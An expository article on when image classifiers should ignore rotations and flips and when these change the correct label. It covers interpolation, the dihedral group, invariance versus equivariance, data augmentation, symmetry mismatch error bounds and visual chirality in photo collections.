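# Rotated and flipped images: when neural networks should ignore the change and when it alters the meaning

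## Rotations, flips and the terms used to describe their effects

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Some pictures are tilted, upside down or mirrored because someone held the phone sideways, scanned a page the wrong way round or edited the file. Whether the classifier should ignore this depends on the picture and on what people want to know about it.

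A photograph of a coin still shows a coin after being rotated by 180°, so a program that separates coins from banknotes should give it the same label. But a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated by 180°, and a digit classifier that still outputs 6 has made a mistake.

The two turns are geometrically identical. Both move every pixel to the opposite side of the centre, and we can't tell from that movement alone whether the right answer has changed.

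### Turning an image by an angle

Put the centre of the image at the origin, with x running to the right and y running up. Rotating the image counterclockwise by an angle θ moves the point (x, y) to a new point (x′, y′):

$$x'=x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta\quad\text{and}\quad y'=x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$$

The multipliers of x and y, written in one row for each equation, form the rotation matrix. For a half turn, cos θ is −1 and sin θ is 0, so (x, y) goes to (−x, −y). "Rotation" here always means turning a flat picture in its own plane. Turning a coin over on a table is a change of pose, because it brings the other face into view, and no rearrangement of the pixels in a photograph of the first face could produce the other face.

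The formula is exact, but digital images are not continuous. They hold values only at the points of a grid, and most angles carry grid points to places between grid points. Software therefore works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it applies the inverse rotation, finds the spot in the old image that the pixel comes from, and estimates the value there from the neighbours. The usual estimate is bilinear interpolation, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write out as a sum over the old pixel values p:

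$$I(a,b)=\sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\cdot\max(0,\,1-|a-k|)\cdot\max(0,\,1-|b-l|)$$

Only the grid points right around (a, b) get a weight above zero, and closer ones get more. Suppose the angle is 45° and the new pixel lies one step to the right of the centre. Its source is 0.71 steps to the right of the centre and 0.71 steps below it. The nearest old pixel supplies half of the new value, two others supply about 21% each, and the centre pixel supplies the remaining 9% or so. Every new pixel is a blend of this kind, so fine detail blurs, and rotating the picture back by 45° leaves a difference from the original, called the interpolation error.

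A second problem is that when a square picture turns by 45° inside a frame of fixed size, its corners leave the frame and about 17% of the frame has no source pixel. Filling this area is called padding, and the common choices are black or a reflection of the picture at its border. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained with one kind of padding lost a good deal of accuracy on images padded the other way. Choosing between the two at random for each training image restored accuracy to roughly the better of the two results.

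Another option is to enlarge the canvas, rotate the picture, and then cut out the largest upright rectangle that contains only picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, did this when training networks to estimate the angle of a rotated photograph, since black corners would have revealed the angle. Cropping was not enough, because JPEG compression stores a photograph in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. The grid turns with the picture, and some networks learned to work out the angle from it. (A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so it fixes the angle only up to multiples of 90°.) Compressing each picture again after rotation suppressed the rotated grid. A photograph rotated by software therefore differs slightly from one taken with a tilted camera, and a test on the first kind only approximates a test on the second.

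### The eight exact versions of a square image

Quarter turns avoid these problems. At 90°, 180° and 270° the sines and cosines are 0, 1 or −1, so in a square image every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position and every corner lands on a corner. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) made a 90° turn by swapping the image's rows with its columns and then flipping the result top to bottom. For 180°, they flipped the image once in each direction. They considered it an advantage that these operations, unlike resizing, leave no easily detectable traces.

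A left-right flip sends (x, y) to (−x, y), so, like a quarter turn, it only moves pixels to new positions. The four quarter turns (including "no turn"), each with or without a flip, give eight versions of any square image.

| Counterclockwise turn | Turn only: (x, y) goes to | Turn, then left-right flip: (x, y) goes to | The turn and flip together amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (x, y) | (−x, y) | a left-right mirror image |
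| 90° | (−y, x) | (y, x) | a mirror image across the diagonal that rises to the right |
| 180° | (−x, −y) | (x, −y) | a top-to-bottom mirror image |
| 270° | (y, −x) | (−y, −x) | a mirror image across the diagonal that falls to the right |

Any sequence of quarter turns and flips has the same effect as one of these eight transformations. Mathematicians call such a closed collection a group, and this one is the dihedral group of the square. *GC-LIF* (2026), a paper on networks with rotation and flip symmetry built in, gives the general count as 2n transformations for n equally spaced rotations, each with or without a flip. Steps of 45° would make sixteen, but half of those need interpolation.

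An image's orbit is the set of images that the chosen transformations can produce from it. Under quarter turns and flips, the orbit of most square photographs has eight members. A symmetrical picture has fewer, and a plain disc centred on a plain background has just one. A quarter turn changes an oblong photograph from landscape to portrait format, or the reverse. Only the half turn, the horizontal and vertical flips, and leaving the picture unchanged keep its frame the same.

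*Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists biology, astronomy, medicine and aerial photography as fields whose images often have partial or full rotational symmetry. It gives positions on a Go board as an example of symmetry under all eight combinations of quarter-turn rotations and flips.

### Why no rotation undoes a flip

In some plain typefaces, the letters b, d, p and q are flipped or rotated copies of one shape. A left-right flip changes b into d, and a half turn changes b into q. No rotation changes d back into b, because a half turn gives p and other angles leave the letter sideways or slanted.

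Determinants prove that no rotation, whatever its angle, can undo a left-right flip. A rotation matrix has determinant cos²θ + sin²θ, which is always 1, and the flip has determinant −1. When one transformation follows another, their determinants multiply, so a flip followed by a rotation always has determinant −1, whereas the transformation that leaves an image unchanged has determinant 1. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) use the same fact to record whether a combined transformation mirrors the image, by computing (1 − determinant)/2, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

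A property of a transformation may not apply to every image. For example, a mirrored capital A still looks like a capital A, so there is nothing to undo.

A top-to-bottom flip adds no new ingredient. It is a left-right flip followed by a half turn:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A left-right flip turns b into d, and a half turn then turns d into p, which is b flipped top to bottom. So if a classifier's output stays the same under every left-right flip and every half turn, it must also stay the same under every top-to-bottom flip, even if the classifier was never trained on such flips.

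### The right answer and the model's answer

Cohen and colleagues describe a classifier as a function f that computes a score for each class from an image x. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The true label is the correct answer for that image in a given task, as competent people would give it, so whether a rotation changes the true label can depend on the task. If the task is "coin or banknote?", turning a photograph of a coin by a half turn doesn't change its true label. If the task is "is this photograph the right way up?" and the coin bears a portrait, the same half turn changes the true label from yes to no. Nobody could answer the second question for a blank metal disc. Gidaris and colleagues assume that people can usually tell how far a picture has been turned, but they note that images showing only round objects are an exception.

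A classifier f is invariant to a transformation T if transforming the input does not change the output, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x. A classifier that outputs "coin" for a photograph in all four quarter turns is invariant to those rotations on that photograph. Invariance of the predicted label is weaker than invariance of the scores, because the scores can change slightly without changing which class scores highest. Invariance does not imply correctness, since a classifier that outputs "coin" for every image is invariant to every transformation.

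Often a network's output should change in a predictable way when the image is rotated or flipped. A detector is a network that finds objects and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. Suppose it finds a dog in an image 100 pixels square, and the box stretches from 10 to 30 across and from 20 to 60 up, measured from the bottom left corner. After a counterclockwise quarter turn, the correct box stretches from 40 to 80 across and from 10 to 30 up. The label "dog" should stay the same, but the box should turn with the image, because the old box would miss the dog entirely.

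This second behaviour is called equivariance. In symbols, f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is the change in the output that matches the change T in the input. T′ need not resemble T. If a network estimates how far a photograph has been turned, a further turn of 30° should add 30° to its answer, and *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates a case in which rotating the input shifts the output sideways. If T′ does nothing, f is invariant, so every invariant function is also trivially equivariant. Cohen and Welling consider equivariance more useful than invariance inside a deep network, because later layers have to check whether features are in the right arrangement, and invariant features no longer carry that information. For example, two eyes and a mouth make a face only if the mouth is in the right place relative to the eyes.

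Many tasks do not need full invariance. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify runway detection for landing, when an aircraft may bank a little but is not upside down. They ask whether an image classifier is robust over a range of angles, meaning that for an image x it classifies correctly, the true class keeps the highest score at every angle between a lower and an upper limit. A digit classifier that outputs 6 for a certain handwritten 6 at every tilt from −15° to 15°, and 9 once the digit is upside down, is robust over that range but not invariant to rotation, which is the desirable combination for reading digits.

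Showing that a classifier works at every angle in a range takes a proof, because a test covers only some of the angles. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30° either way, so that the pictures would still look much the same to people, and tried 31 evenly spaced angles, 2° apart. A classifier that passes such a test may still fail at an angle in between, and the angles at which their classifiers failed did not form one unbroken range.

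### Data augmentation

The most common way to make a classifier less sensitive to rotations and flips is data augmentation, which means training it on transformed copies of the data, usually with the original labels. In one training scheme, Engstrom and colleagues applied a new random rotation of up to 30° and a small random shift to each training image at every step, and kept the label. Keeping the label is safe only if the transformation has not changed the right answer. *Meta Pseudo Labels*, a 2020 paper on training image classifiers, left out all rotations for photographs of house numbers because they can make digits such as 6 and 9 hard to tell apart. It also left out sideways shifts, because an 8 shifted halfway out of the picture can look like a 3. According to *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022), rotations of 1°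 to 30° can help with most image classification tasks, but large ones are usually unsafe, especially for text.

### Stability and label preservation

Stability under a rotation or flip is a property of the model, and one can test it without labels by transforming images and comparing the outputs. A transformation is label-preserving if it leaves the true label unchanged for the images and the question at hand. This is a property of the task and depends on what the images mean to the people who use them, so no measurement on a network can establish it. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) makes the same distinction by treating the model and the ground truth as two functions, each with its own symmetries, which often do not match in practice.

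Engineers usually match a model's invariance to its task by changing the model or its training, but they can also change the task. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) did this in an experiment with handwritten digits. The aim was a classifier invariant to quarter turns, so the experiment left out the digit 9, which looks like an upside-down 6.

Once the task includes the 9 again, a classifier that outputs 6 for both the upright 6 and the same digit turned upside down is stable, but it misclassifies the rotated image. A classifier that changes its output may also be wrong, because the correct new output is 9 and it could output 4 instead. A coin remains a coin after a half turn, so any switch from "coin" to "banknote" is an error, whatever the coin's original orientation.

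## When a rotation or flip changes the correct answer

The effect of a left-right flip on a road photograph depends on the markings painted on the road. Jayasinghe, Hemachandra and colleagues (2021), in *CeyMo*, published a collection of road photographs with eleven kinds of markings for a program to detect. Their training images contained 260 right arrows but only 118 left arrows, so they flipped images with arrows to get more left arrows. They did not flip images that contained the word "slow" or a bus-lane or cycle-lane marking, because these lose their meaning when mirrored. A diamond marking is still a diamond after a flip.

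### Four possible outcomes

Sometimes a rotation or flip changes nothing that matters to the task. A close-up of gravel still shows gravel at any angle, and nobody could tell which way up the original was. Besides the round objects that Gidaris and colleagues mentioned, *Experimenting with Self-Supervision using Rotation Prediction for Image Captioning* (2021) lists other radially symmetric things, such as flowers, and things without a consistent shape, such as rocks.

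A rotation can change a 6 into a 9, and a rotation or flip can change one of the letters b, d, p and q into another. A flip also changes a right-turn sign into a left-turn sign. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* therefore treats flips as safe for ordinary object photographs but potentially unsafe for digits and text. For the same reason, *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) avoids rotations and flips, and creates new training images by pasting the standard drawing of one sign over another.

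A flip may affect only a few classes in a task. In *Retro-Actions*, Price and Damen (2019) went through the classes of two video datasets by hand. In Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, 21 of the 27 classes keep their label under a left-right flip. The other six swap labels in pairs because they involve movement in one horizontal direction. In Something-Something, which shows people handling objects, 168 classes keep their label and six swap. Those six are about 3% of the classes, so a network could get all of them wrong and still have good average accuracy.

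A rotation or flip can also leave the class the same but change another fact about the picture. If we turn a photograph of a standing man by 90°, it still shows a man, but he appears to be lying down. When such a change is predictable, developers can correct the label along with the image. In *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020), a network learns to steer from camera images. The developers flipped each frame from the centre camera with a probability of one half, and reversed the sign of the steering angle for the flipped frames. They did not flip frames from the side cameras, because a flip exchanges the left and right viewpoints and would have made the steering correction for those cameras wrong.

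To train a system that answers questions about images, *Pythia v0.1* (2018) mirrored images and swapped "left" and "right" in the questions and answers. Accuracy rose from 68.49% to 69.24%, but the paper added data from two other collections at the same time, so it's unclear how much the mirroring contributed. Swapping words is also crude, since it would change "Is this the right bus?" into "Is this the left bus?".

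Finally, the result may be an image that does not occur in the task. Dashboard cameras don't normally photograph streets upside down, and the word "slow" isn't painted on roads in mirror writing. Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, based their method on the assumption that the usual transformations almost never turn a plane into a car, but may well turn it into an unrecognisable picture that belongs to no class. To illustrate this, they searched at random for sequences of transformations that would make a classifier assign small photographs to a different class. The results rarely resembled the new class, and often no longer looked like normal photographs. The assumption is reasonable for planes and cars, but not for the digits 6 and 9, because a half turn changes each into the other.

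### The same image under different questions

Suppose a photograph shows a man standing to the left of a bicycle, with a watch on his left wrist. The table gives the correct answers to four questions, based only on what the picture shows.

| Question | Original | Turned by 10° | Turned by 90° | Turned by 180° | Flipped left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a bicycle? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
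| Is the man to the left of the bicycle in the picture? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Is the watch on the man's left wrist? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| By how many degrees is the picture tilted? | 0 | 10 | 90 | 180 | 0 |

Whether the change in any column is safe depends on the question. Even the 10° turn changes the answer to the last question.

*Self-Aug* (2025) gives examples that match a question to the image change that would invalidate it. A top-to-bottom flip invalidates "Is the mirror above the TV?", and a left-right flip invalidates a question about whether a cat is on the right side of a laptop. Flips don't invalidate "How many people are in the image?", but covering part of the picture can. *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) avoids rotations and flips because the stored answer to a question about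 direction may no longer be true after them.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested how rotating an image affects the answers that vision-language models, which take an image and text as input, give to different kinds of questions. They used another model to sort the questions in a benchmark into those whose answers a rotation should affect, such as which way a turtle sculpture is facing, and those whose answers it should not, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. Then they rotated the images in steps of 30° through a full circle. Answers to the orientation questions changed much more often, as they should, although a changed answer is not necessarily correct. Answers to a considerable number of the other questions also changed, even though rotation should not affect them.

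The sorting was not perfect. One question on the orientation list asks whether a mural shows a woman sitting with her right arm outstretched. If "right" means the woman's own right, rotating the image can't change which arm it is.

Whether a rotation changes the correct answer also depends on which labels are available. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) points out that the digit 1 becomes the Chinese character for "one" after a quarter turn. This turn changes the class if the dataset includes Chinese characters as well as Western digits, but if it has only upright Western digits, the turn produces an image that doesn't occur in the dataset.

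### Two meanings of "semantic"

Two groups of researchers seem to contradict each other about whether rotation changes the meaning of an image. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) prove that predictions stay the same over a range of transformations. They call rotation a "semantic transformation", by which they mean a change that leaves the underlying meaning intact. In their example, an image of a car rotated by 10° still contains a car.

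*Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is about contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels by making its representations of two versions of the same image more similar. The researchers cite an earlier finding that using rotated versions made the representations worse, and say this is because rotation "largely affects image semantics".

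Different rotation angles explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues consider rotations of up to 30° either way for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while Miyai and colleagues use rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°. But the angles can't be the whole explanation, because a photograph of a car still shows a car after a 180° rotation.

Whether orientation matters also depends on the task. The classifiers that Li and colleagues study only have to identify the object. Miyai and colleagues train a network whose representations should be useful for later tasks, and some of those may depend on which way up an object is. They therefore treat orientation as part of an image's meaning, at least when the image has a clear orientation. They test for this by measuring how hard it is for a network to identify which quarter turn they applied. By this test, 12.4% of the training images in CIFAR-100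 and 30.7% of those in Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small photographs, have no clear orientation. Rotating an image that has a clear orientation does not necessarily change its class, since a rotated car is still a car.

Neither usage holds for every task. A 10° turn changes the correct answer when the task is straightening scanned pages, while a half turn doesn't change the correct label for a photo of gravel. Here, "semantic change" means a change in what an image shows or means that matters to the task, whichever operation caused it.

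The term "label-invariant" can mislead in the same way. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) lists flips among the label-invariant transformations for handwritten digits, but training with top-to-bottom flips lowered accuracy from 98.08% to 97.30%, and training with left-right flips lowered it to 97.37%. These drops alone don't show that flipping turned some digits into others, because inverting the colours can't do that and still lowered accuracy to 97.29%.

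### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose built-in symmetry does not exactly match their task. They distinguished three situations and defined each for a task as a whole. Because a single task can contain more than one of these situations, *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* applies the definitions separately to each image x and each transformation g.

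Let p(x) be the probability density of image x in the task, which is zero for images that don't occur, and let f(x) be its true label. Suppose a classifier's output is the same for x and for the transformed image gx, and that x itself occurs. The symmetry is then

- correct at x under g if p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) = f(x),
- incorrect if p(gx) > 0 and f(gx) ≠ f(x),
- extrinsic if p(gx) = 0.

The paper classes each pairing of an image with a rotation or flip as exactly one of correct, incorrect or extrinsic. Under a half turn, the digit 0 is correct because it still reads as 0, 6 is incorrect because it becomes a 9, and 4 is extrinsic because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

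An equivariant network's output should change along with its input, so we compare f(gx) with the suitably changed label, gf(x). In the steering example, the symmetry is correct if the angle must change sign when the road is mirrored, but incorrect wherever the road bends if the network must give the same angle for both images.

The extrinsic case is less sharply bounded than its definition suggests. One upside-down photograph of a street among a million photographs makes p(gx) greater than zero but hardly changes the task. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) covers the more general case where an image and its transformed copy are not equally likely.

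### The least error that an invariant classifier can make

An invariant classifier must give the same label to every image in an orbit. If the orbit contains images with different true labels, some of them will be wrong whatever the classifier outputs. The best it can do is to choose the label that accounts for most of the probability in that orbit. *A General Theory* calls the remaining probability the total dissent, k, and proves that a classifier h which is invariant to a group G of transformations has at least this error rate:

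$$\mathrm{err}(h)\ \ge\ \int_F k(Gx)\,dx,\qquad k(Gx)=\min_{y}\int_{Gx}p(z)\,\mathbf{1}[f(z)\neq y]\,dz$$

Here Gx is the orbit of x. The term in square brackets is 1 for images whose true label differs from y and 0 for the others, and the set F contains one representative of each orbit. With a finite number of images, the integrals are sums.

Imagine a program that reads digits printed in one typeface, so that all 6s are identical, all 9s are identical, and each is the other turned by 180°. Suppose 12% of the inputs are 6s and 8% are 9s. A classifier that is invariant to half turns has three options for this orbit:

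- output 6, and be wrong on the 9s, which are 8% of all inputs,
- output 9, and be wrong on the 6s, which are 12%,
- output something else, and be wrong on all 20%.

So its accuracy can't exceed 92%, even if it classifies all the other digits correctly. A larger network or more training data would not help. The classifier that reaches 92% gets every 9 wrong.

With more than one typeface, we add up the smaller share for each pair of shapes, and the total can be less than 8%. Suppose typeface A's 6s make up 11% of the inputs and its 9s make up 2%, while typeface B's make up 1% and 6%. The totals are still 12% for 6s and 8% for 9s. If the two typefaces' shapes differ enough to tell apart, a classifier can output 6 for A's pair and 9 for B's pair, and it errs on 2% + 1% = 3% of inputs.

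The theorem also assumes that each image appears as often in use as it did in training. Suppose a classifier in the one-typeface example labels both 6s and 9s as 6. If it is then used in an office where 9s are 12% of the digits and 6s are 8%, its error rate rises to 12%.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the original example, an invariant classifier that outputs 6 for the shared orbit is right 12 times out of 20, so its confidence should be 60%. The paper's experiments showed that a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the task's can increase calibration error.

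*A General Theory* also tests the bound on real digits by comparing an ordinary convolutional network with one that is invariant to all eight combinations of quarter turns and flips. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent.

| Digits and network | All ten digits | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 96.62 | 99.81 | 97.06 | 98.04 | 92.90 | 94.93 | 97.85 | 96.13 |
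| Printed, invariant | 92.50 | 99.71 | 96.94 | 97.91 | 93.52 | 63.08 | 98.42 | 76.17 |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 98.21 | 99.51 | 98.62 | 98.08 | 98.47 | 97.99 | 97.04 | 96.81 |
| Handwritten, invariant | 96.15 | 98.93 | 91.84 | 95.49 | 95.04 | 93.71 | 95.67 | 95.34 |

On printed digits, nearly all of the lost accuracy is on 6 and 9. The calculated ceiling on overall accuracy was 90%, and the invariant network exceeded it by 2.5 percentage points. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the calculation assumed that a rotated 9 always looks identical to a 6. The researchers suspect that the two differ slightly in some fonts, which would help the network tell them apart. Handwritten 6s and 9s differ even more.

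A top-to-bottom flip can make a handwritten 2 look like a 5, and a quarter turn followed by such a flip can make a handwritten 4 look like a 7. The same paper classes the 4 as extrinsic under a half turn, but it can be incorrect under the quarter turn and flip, which someone who checks only half turns will miss.

### When the transformed image never occurs

Extrinsic symmetry does not raise the lower bound, because the classifier will never have to label images that don't occur. It might even help, and Wang and colleagues found that it often did.

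Researchers showed networks pairs of images of three coloured ducks. In the second image of each pair, all the ducks had turned by the same multiple of 45°, and the network had to name the angle. When the camera points straight down, rotating both images together does not change the correct answer, so the network should be invariant to that rotation. The researchers then altered the images to imitate real complications, such as a slanted camera. With a slanted camera, ducks that turn on the ground do not look like a rotated photograph of the ducks, and the camera would never produce such a rotated photograph.

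Even so, the network with built-in rotation symmetry did better than an ordinary one in every extrinsic version of the task, especially when training data were scarce. Training the ordinary network on rotated copies worked nearly as well. The built-in symmetry was apparently close enough to the right one to reduce how much the network had to learn.

One version of the task had incorrect symmetry. The researchers reversed the sign of the correct angle whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one in the first image. Rotating the scene can change which duck is on the left, and hence the answer. The reversal makes no difference for two of the eight possible answers, 0° and 180°. For the other six, half of each orbit has the opposite answer, so an invariant network can be right at most half of the time. Its overall accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and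 the ordinary network did better.

*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) found the same contrast in an artificial problem with a mirror symmetry. When the training data covered only positive values, the assumption of symmetry improved estimates for negative values without worsening the rest. When the assumption was incorrect, results worsened gradually as the violation grew, mostly where the symmetry failed.

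*A General Theory* describes a robot task in which extrinsic symmetry was harmful. The robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The workspace was coloured in shades of grey from ten bands of brightness, with the odd-numbered bands on the left half and the even-numbered ones on the right. Mirroring a scene would put the shades on the wrong sides, so mirrored scenes never occurred. A network whose action had to flip whenever the scene flipped succeeded in 71.5% of tests, and an ordinary network in 99.5%. The ordinary network could use the difference between left and right directly. The symmetric one could not, so it had to work out the side from the shades of grey, which is much harder.

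A toy example in the same paper shows the mechanism with four points in space. The third coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a plane separates them perfectly. A linear classifier that must ignore the sign of the third coordinate has to use the other two, and in this arrangement it can classify at most three of the four points correctly. The symmetry is extrinsic because changing the sign never moves one point onto another, but ignoring the sign removes the easiest way to tell the classes apart.

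Traffic signs may show a similar effect in ordinary classification. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), adding flipped images to the training data lowered average accuracy on traffic signs by more than 6.5%, and networks confused "no parking" with "no stopping" more often. In the common European design, the first sign has one diagonal bar and the second has two that cross. A mirrored no-parking sign has its bar running the wrong way, so it matches neither real sign. But a network trained to label a bar in either direction as "no parking" may be more likely to give the cross that label too. The drop is an average over all the signs, so we can't tell how much of it came from this confusion.

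### Cases where the true label is unclear

All of this takes for granted that each image has one true label, and for some digits that takes more care.

An 8 is still an 8 after a half turn, even if its lower loop was drawn larger and a careful reader notices that it is upside down. After a quarter turn, it is an 8 lying on its side, or an infinity sign if the task includes mathematical symbols. So we can call the 8 symmetric under half turns, but not under rotation in general.

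A badly written 6 is harder to label. Suppose half of a group of competent readers take it for a 6 and the other half for a 0. The error bound assumes that f(x) is a single label, and here there isn't one. We could record how many readers gave each answer, or we could take on the different task of working out what the writer meant, which is probably what a bank wants to know about a cheque. Rotating the image by 180 degrees may also increase the disagreement, because some readers will now see a 9.

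The surroundings of a digit can show which way up it is. Manufacturers of billiard balls often underline the 6 and the 9. When a ball with an underlined 6 is upside down, the line is above the digit, so players still read it as a 6. With the line, a half turn doesn't change the correct label.

There is no exact angle between 0° and 180° at which a 6 becomes a 9, and at 90° many people would say that it is a digit lying on its side. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks* notes that the orientation of people's handwriting varies only within a moderate range, and suggests 30° either way as an example. If we accept that range, 6s occur at angles from −30° to 30°, and a 6 turned by 150° to 210° could be a 9. Rotations into the 120° gap on either side are extrinsic, so it doesn't matter where in the gap a digit reader's answer changes from 6 to 9.

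If someone rotates a whole collection of digits by large angles and keeps the original labels, a 6 turned by 180° is still marked "6", while an upright 9 that looks the same is marked "9". If the shapes matched exactly and were equally common, no classifier could get more than 50% of them right, whether or not it was invariant to rotation. Real handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), a simple linear classifier had a 13% error rate on rotated 6s and 9s with their original labels. When every combination of digit and rotation had its own label, the error rate fell to 1.1%.

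Correct labels can also mislead a network if the transformed images are unusual. Price and Damen expected a flip to exchange the gestures "turning hand clockwise" and "turning hand counterclockwise", so they swapped the labels. Their network then confused the two gestures more than before. Price and Damen think this is because most people in the videos are right-handed. In a right-handed clockwise turn the back of the hand appears first, and in a left-handed one the palm appears first. The swapped labels were correct, but the flipped videos showed left-handed gestures, which were rare in the training data.

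## Mirror images: objects, photographs and left-right labels

The flipped gesture videos that confused Price and Damen's network showed movements that are rare but possible. Whether an object differs from its mirror image doesn't determine whether a collection of photographs does.

### Chiral objects and visual chirality

An object is chiral if no rotation or shift in space makes it match its mirror image. A left shoe is chiral because it never becomes a right shoe, however we turn it. A plain mug is not chiral, since its mirror image is the same mug with the handle pointing another way. A letter b cut out of cardboard isn't chiral either, because we can pick it up and turn it over to make a d, although no rotation within a flat picture turns b into d.

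If an object isn't chiral, flipping a photograph of it has the same effect as photographing it from a different position. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, wanted to know what flips do to whole collections of photographs. Let D(x) be the probability of image x in a collection, and let T be the left-right flip. The collection is perfectly balanced if

$$D(x)=D(Tx)\quad\text{for every image }x,$$

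and its visual chirality is the degree to which this fails. An object is either chiral or not, but a collection can be slightly or strongly chiral.

Chiral objects such as hands don't necessarily make a collection of photographs unbalanced. Left and right hands are mirror images of each other and appear in photographs about equally often, so a flipped photograph of a hand is about as likely as the original. Photographs of hands holding pencils may well be unbalanced, though, because most people write with their right hand.

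An object with one plane of symmetry isn't chiral, but photographs of it are unbalanced if they all show it from the same side of that plane. A car's bodywork, for example, is nearly symmetrical. If a catalogue shows every car from its left side, all the cars face left, and flipping the pictures makes them all face right.

### How well a network can detect a flip

Lin and colleagues measured visual chirality by training networks to tell original photographs from flipped copies. If half of the test images are originals and half are flipped copies, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

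$$A=\tfrac12\sum_x \max\big(D(x),\,D(Tx)\big),$$

because for each image it can only choose the likelier explanation. In a balanced collection, A is 50%. Suppose instead that 80% of the people in a collection wear a watch on the left wrist, 20% wear one on the right, and the photographs are otherwise balanced. The best rule is to answer "original" whenever the watch is on the left wrist, and it is right 80% of the time. A trained network may miss some cues, so its accuracy tends to underestimate the imbalance.

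The main experiment used 700,000 Instagram photographs of people. The researchers started with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, because networks they trained from scratch always picked up faint traces of image processing. They also put each photograph and its flipped copy in the same training batch, which improved accuracy considerably. They tested the networks on Instagram photographs held back from training and on a sample of Flickr photographs that included landscapes and close-ups.

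| Training photographs | Preparation | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | shrunk to 512 × 512 pixels | 92% | 57% |
| All | random 512 × 512 crop | 80% | 59% |
| Only those without text | random 512 × 512 crop | 74% | 55% |

The 92% accuracy is surprisingly high for a task that people often find difficult, but part of it came from traces of JPEG compression. Heatmaps showed that the network often relied on regions near the corners, where compression leaves these traces. Random cropping removed the most obvious ones. Many of the most confident answers then depended on text on clothing or in the background, so the researchers used a text detector to separate out the photographs without text. Accuracy fell again on these, but stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing.

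All three networks did only slightly better than chance on the Flickr photographs. Many of those pictures contain no people, and landscapes contain few of the cues the networks had learned to use.

To find the cues other than text, the researchers sorted photographs into 500 groups according to the region that mattered most to the network. Some groups were easy to explain. Shirts usually button on a consistent side, people tend to wear watches on the left wrist, and they hold phones in a particular way when photographing themselves in a mirror. In another photograph the cue was a guitar. Guitars are nearly symmetrical, but most players put their left hand on the fretboard.

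One group contained faces, and the researchers couldn't see which features showed that an image had been flipped. They trained another network on a collection of 70,000 portraits, and it detected flips with 81% accuracy on portraits from that collection and 60% on a different one. Where a hair parting was visible, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way. That cue alone would give about 67% accuracy on those photographs. More than two thirds of the people also looked towards the left. The researchers offered hair parting and gaze direction as preliminary hypotheses. A face detector selected the portraits and could have selected more faces turned in one direction, which may account for some of the 81% accuracy.

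### Traces left by the camera

A camera can make flips detectable even if every scene it photographs is as common as its mirror image. Suppose a camera prints the date in the bottom right corner. If we mirror the scene before taking the photograph, the date is still readable and on the right, but if we flip the photograph afterward, the date appears on the left in mirror writing.

Lin and colleagues generalised this into a test. A processing step J commutes with the flip T if the order makes no difference:

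$$J(Tx)=T\big(J(x)\big)$$

Suppose that an image x and its mirror image Tx are equally likely before processing by J. If J commutes with T, the processed images J(x) and J(Tx) are still exact mirror images, and the collection remains balanced. If it doesn't, the mirror image of J(x) may be a picture that the camera never produces, and a network can learn to recognise such pictures as flipped.

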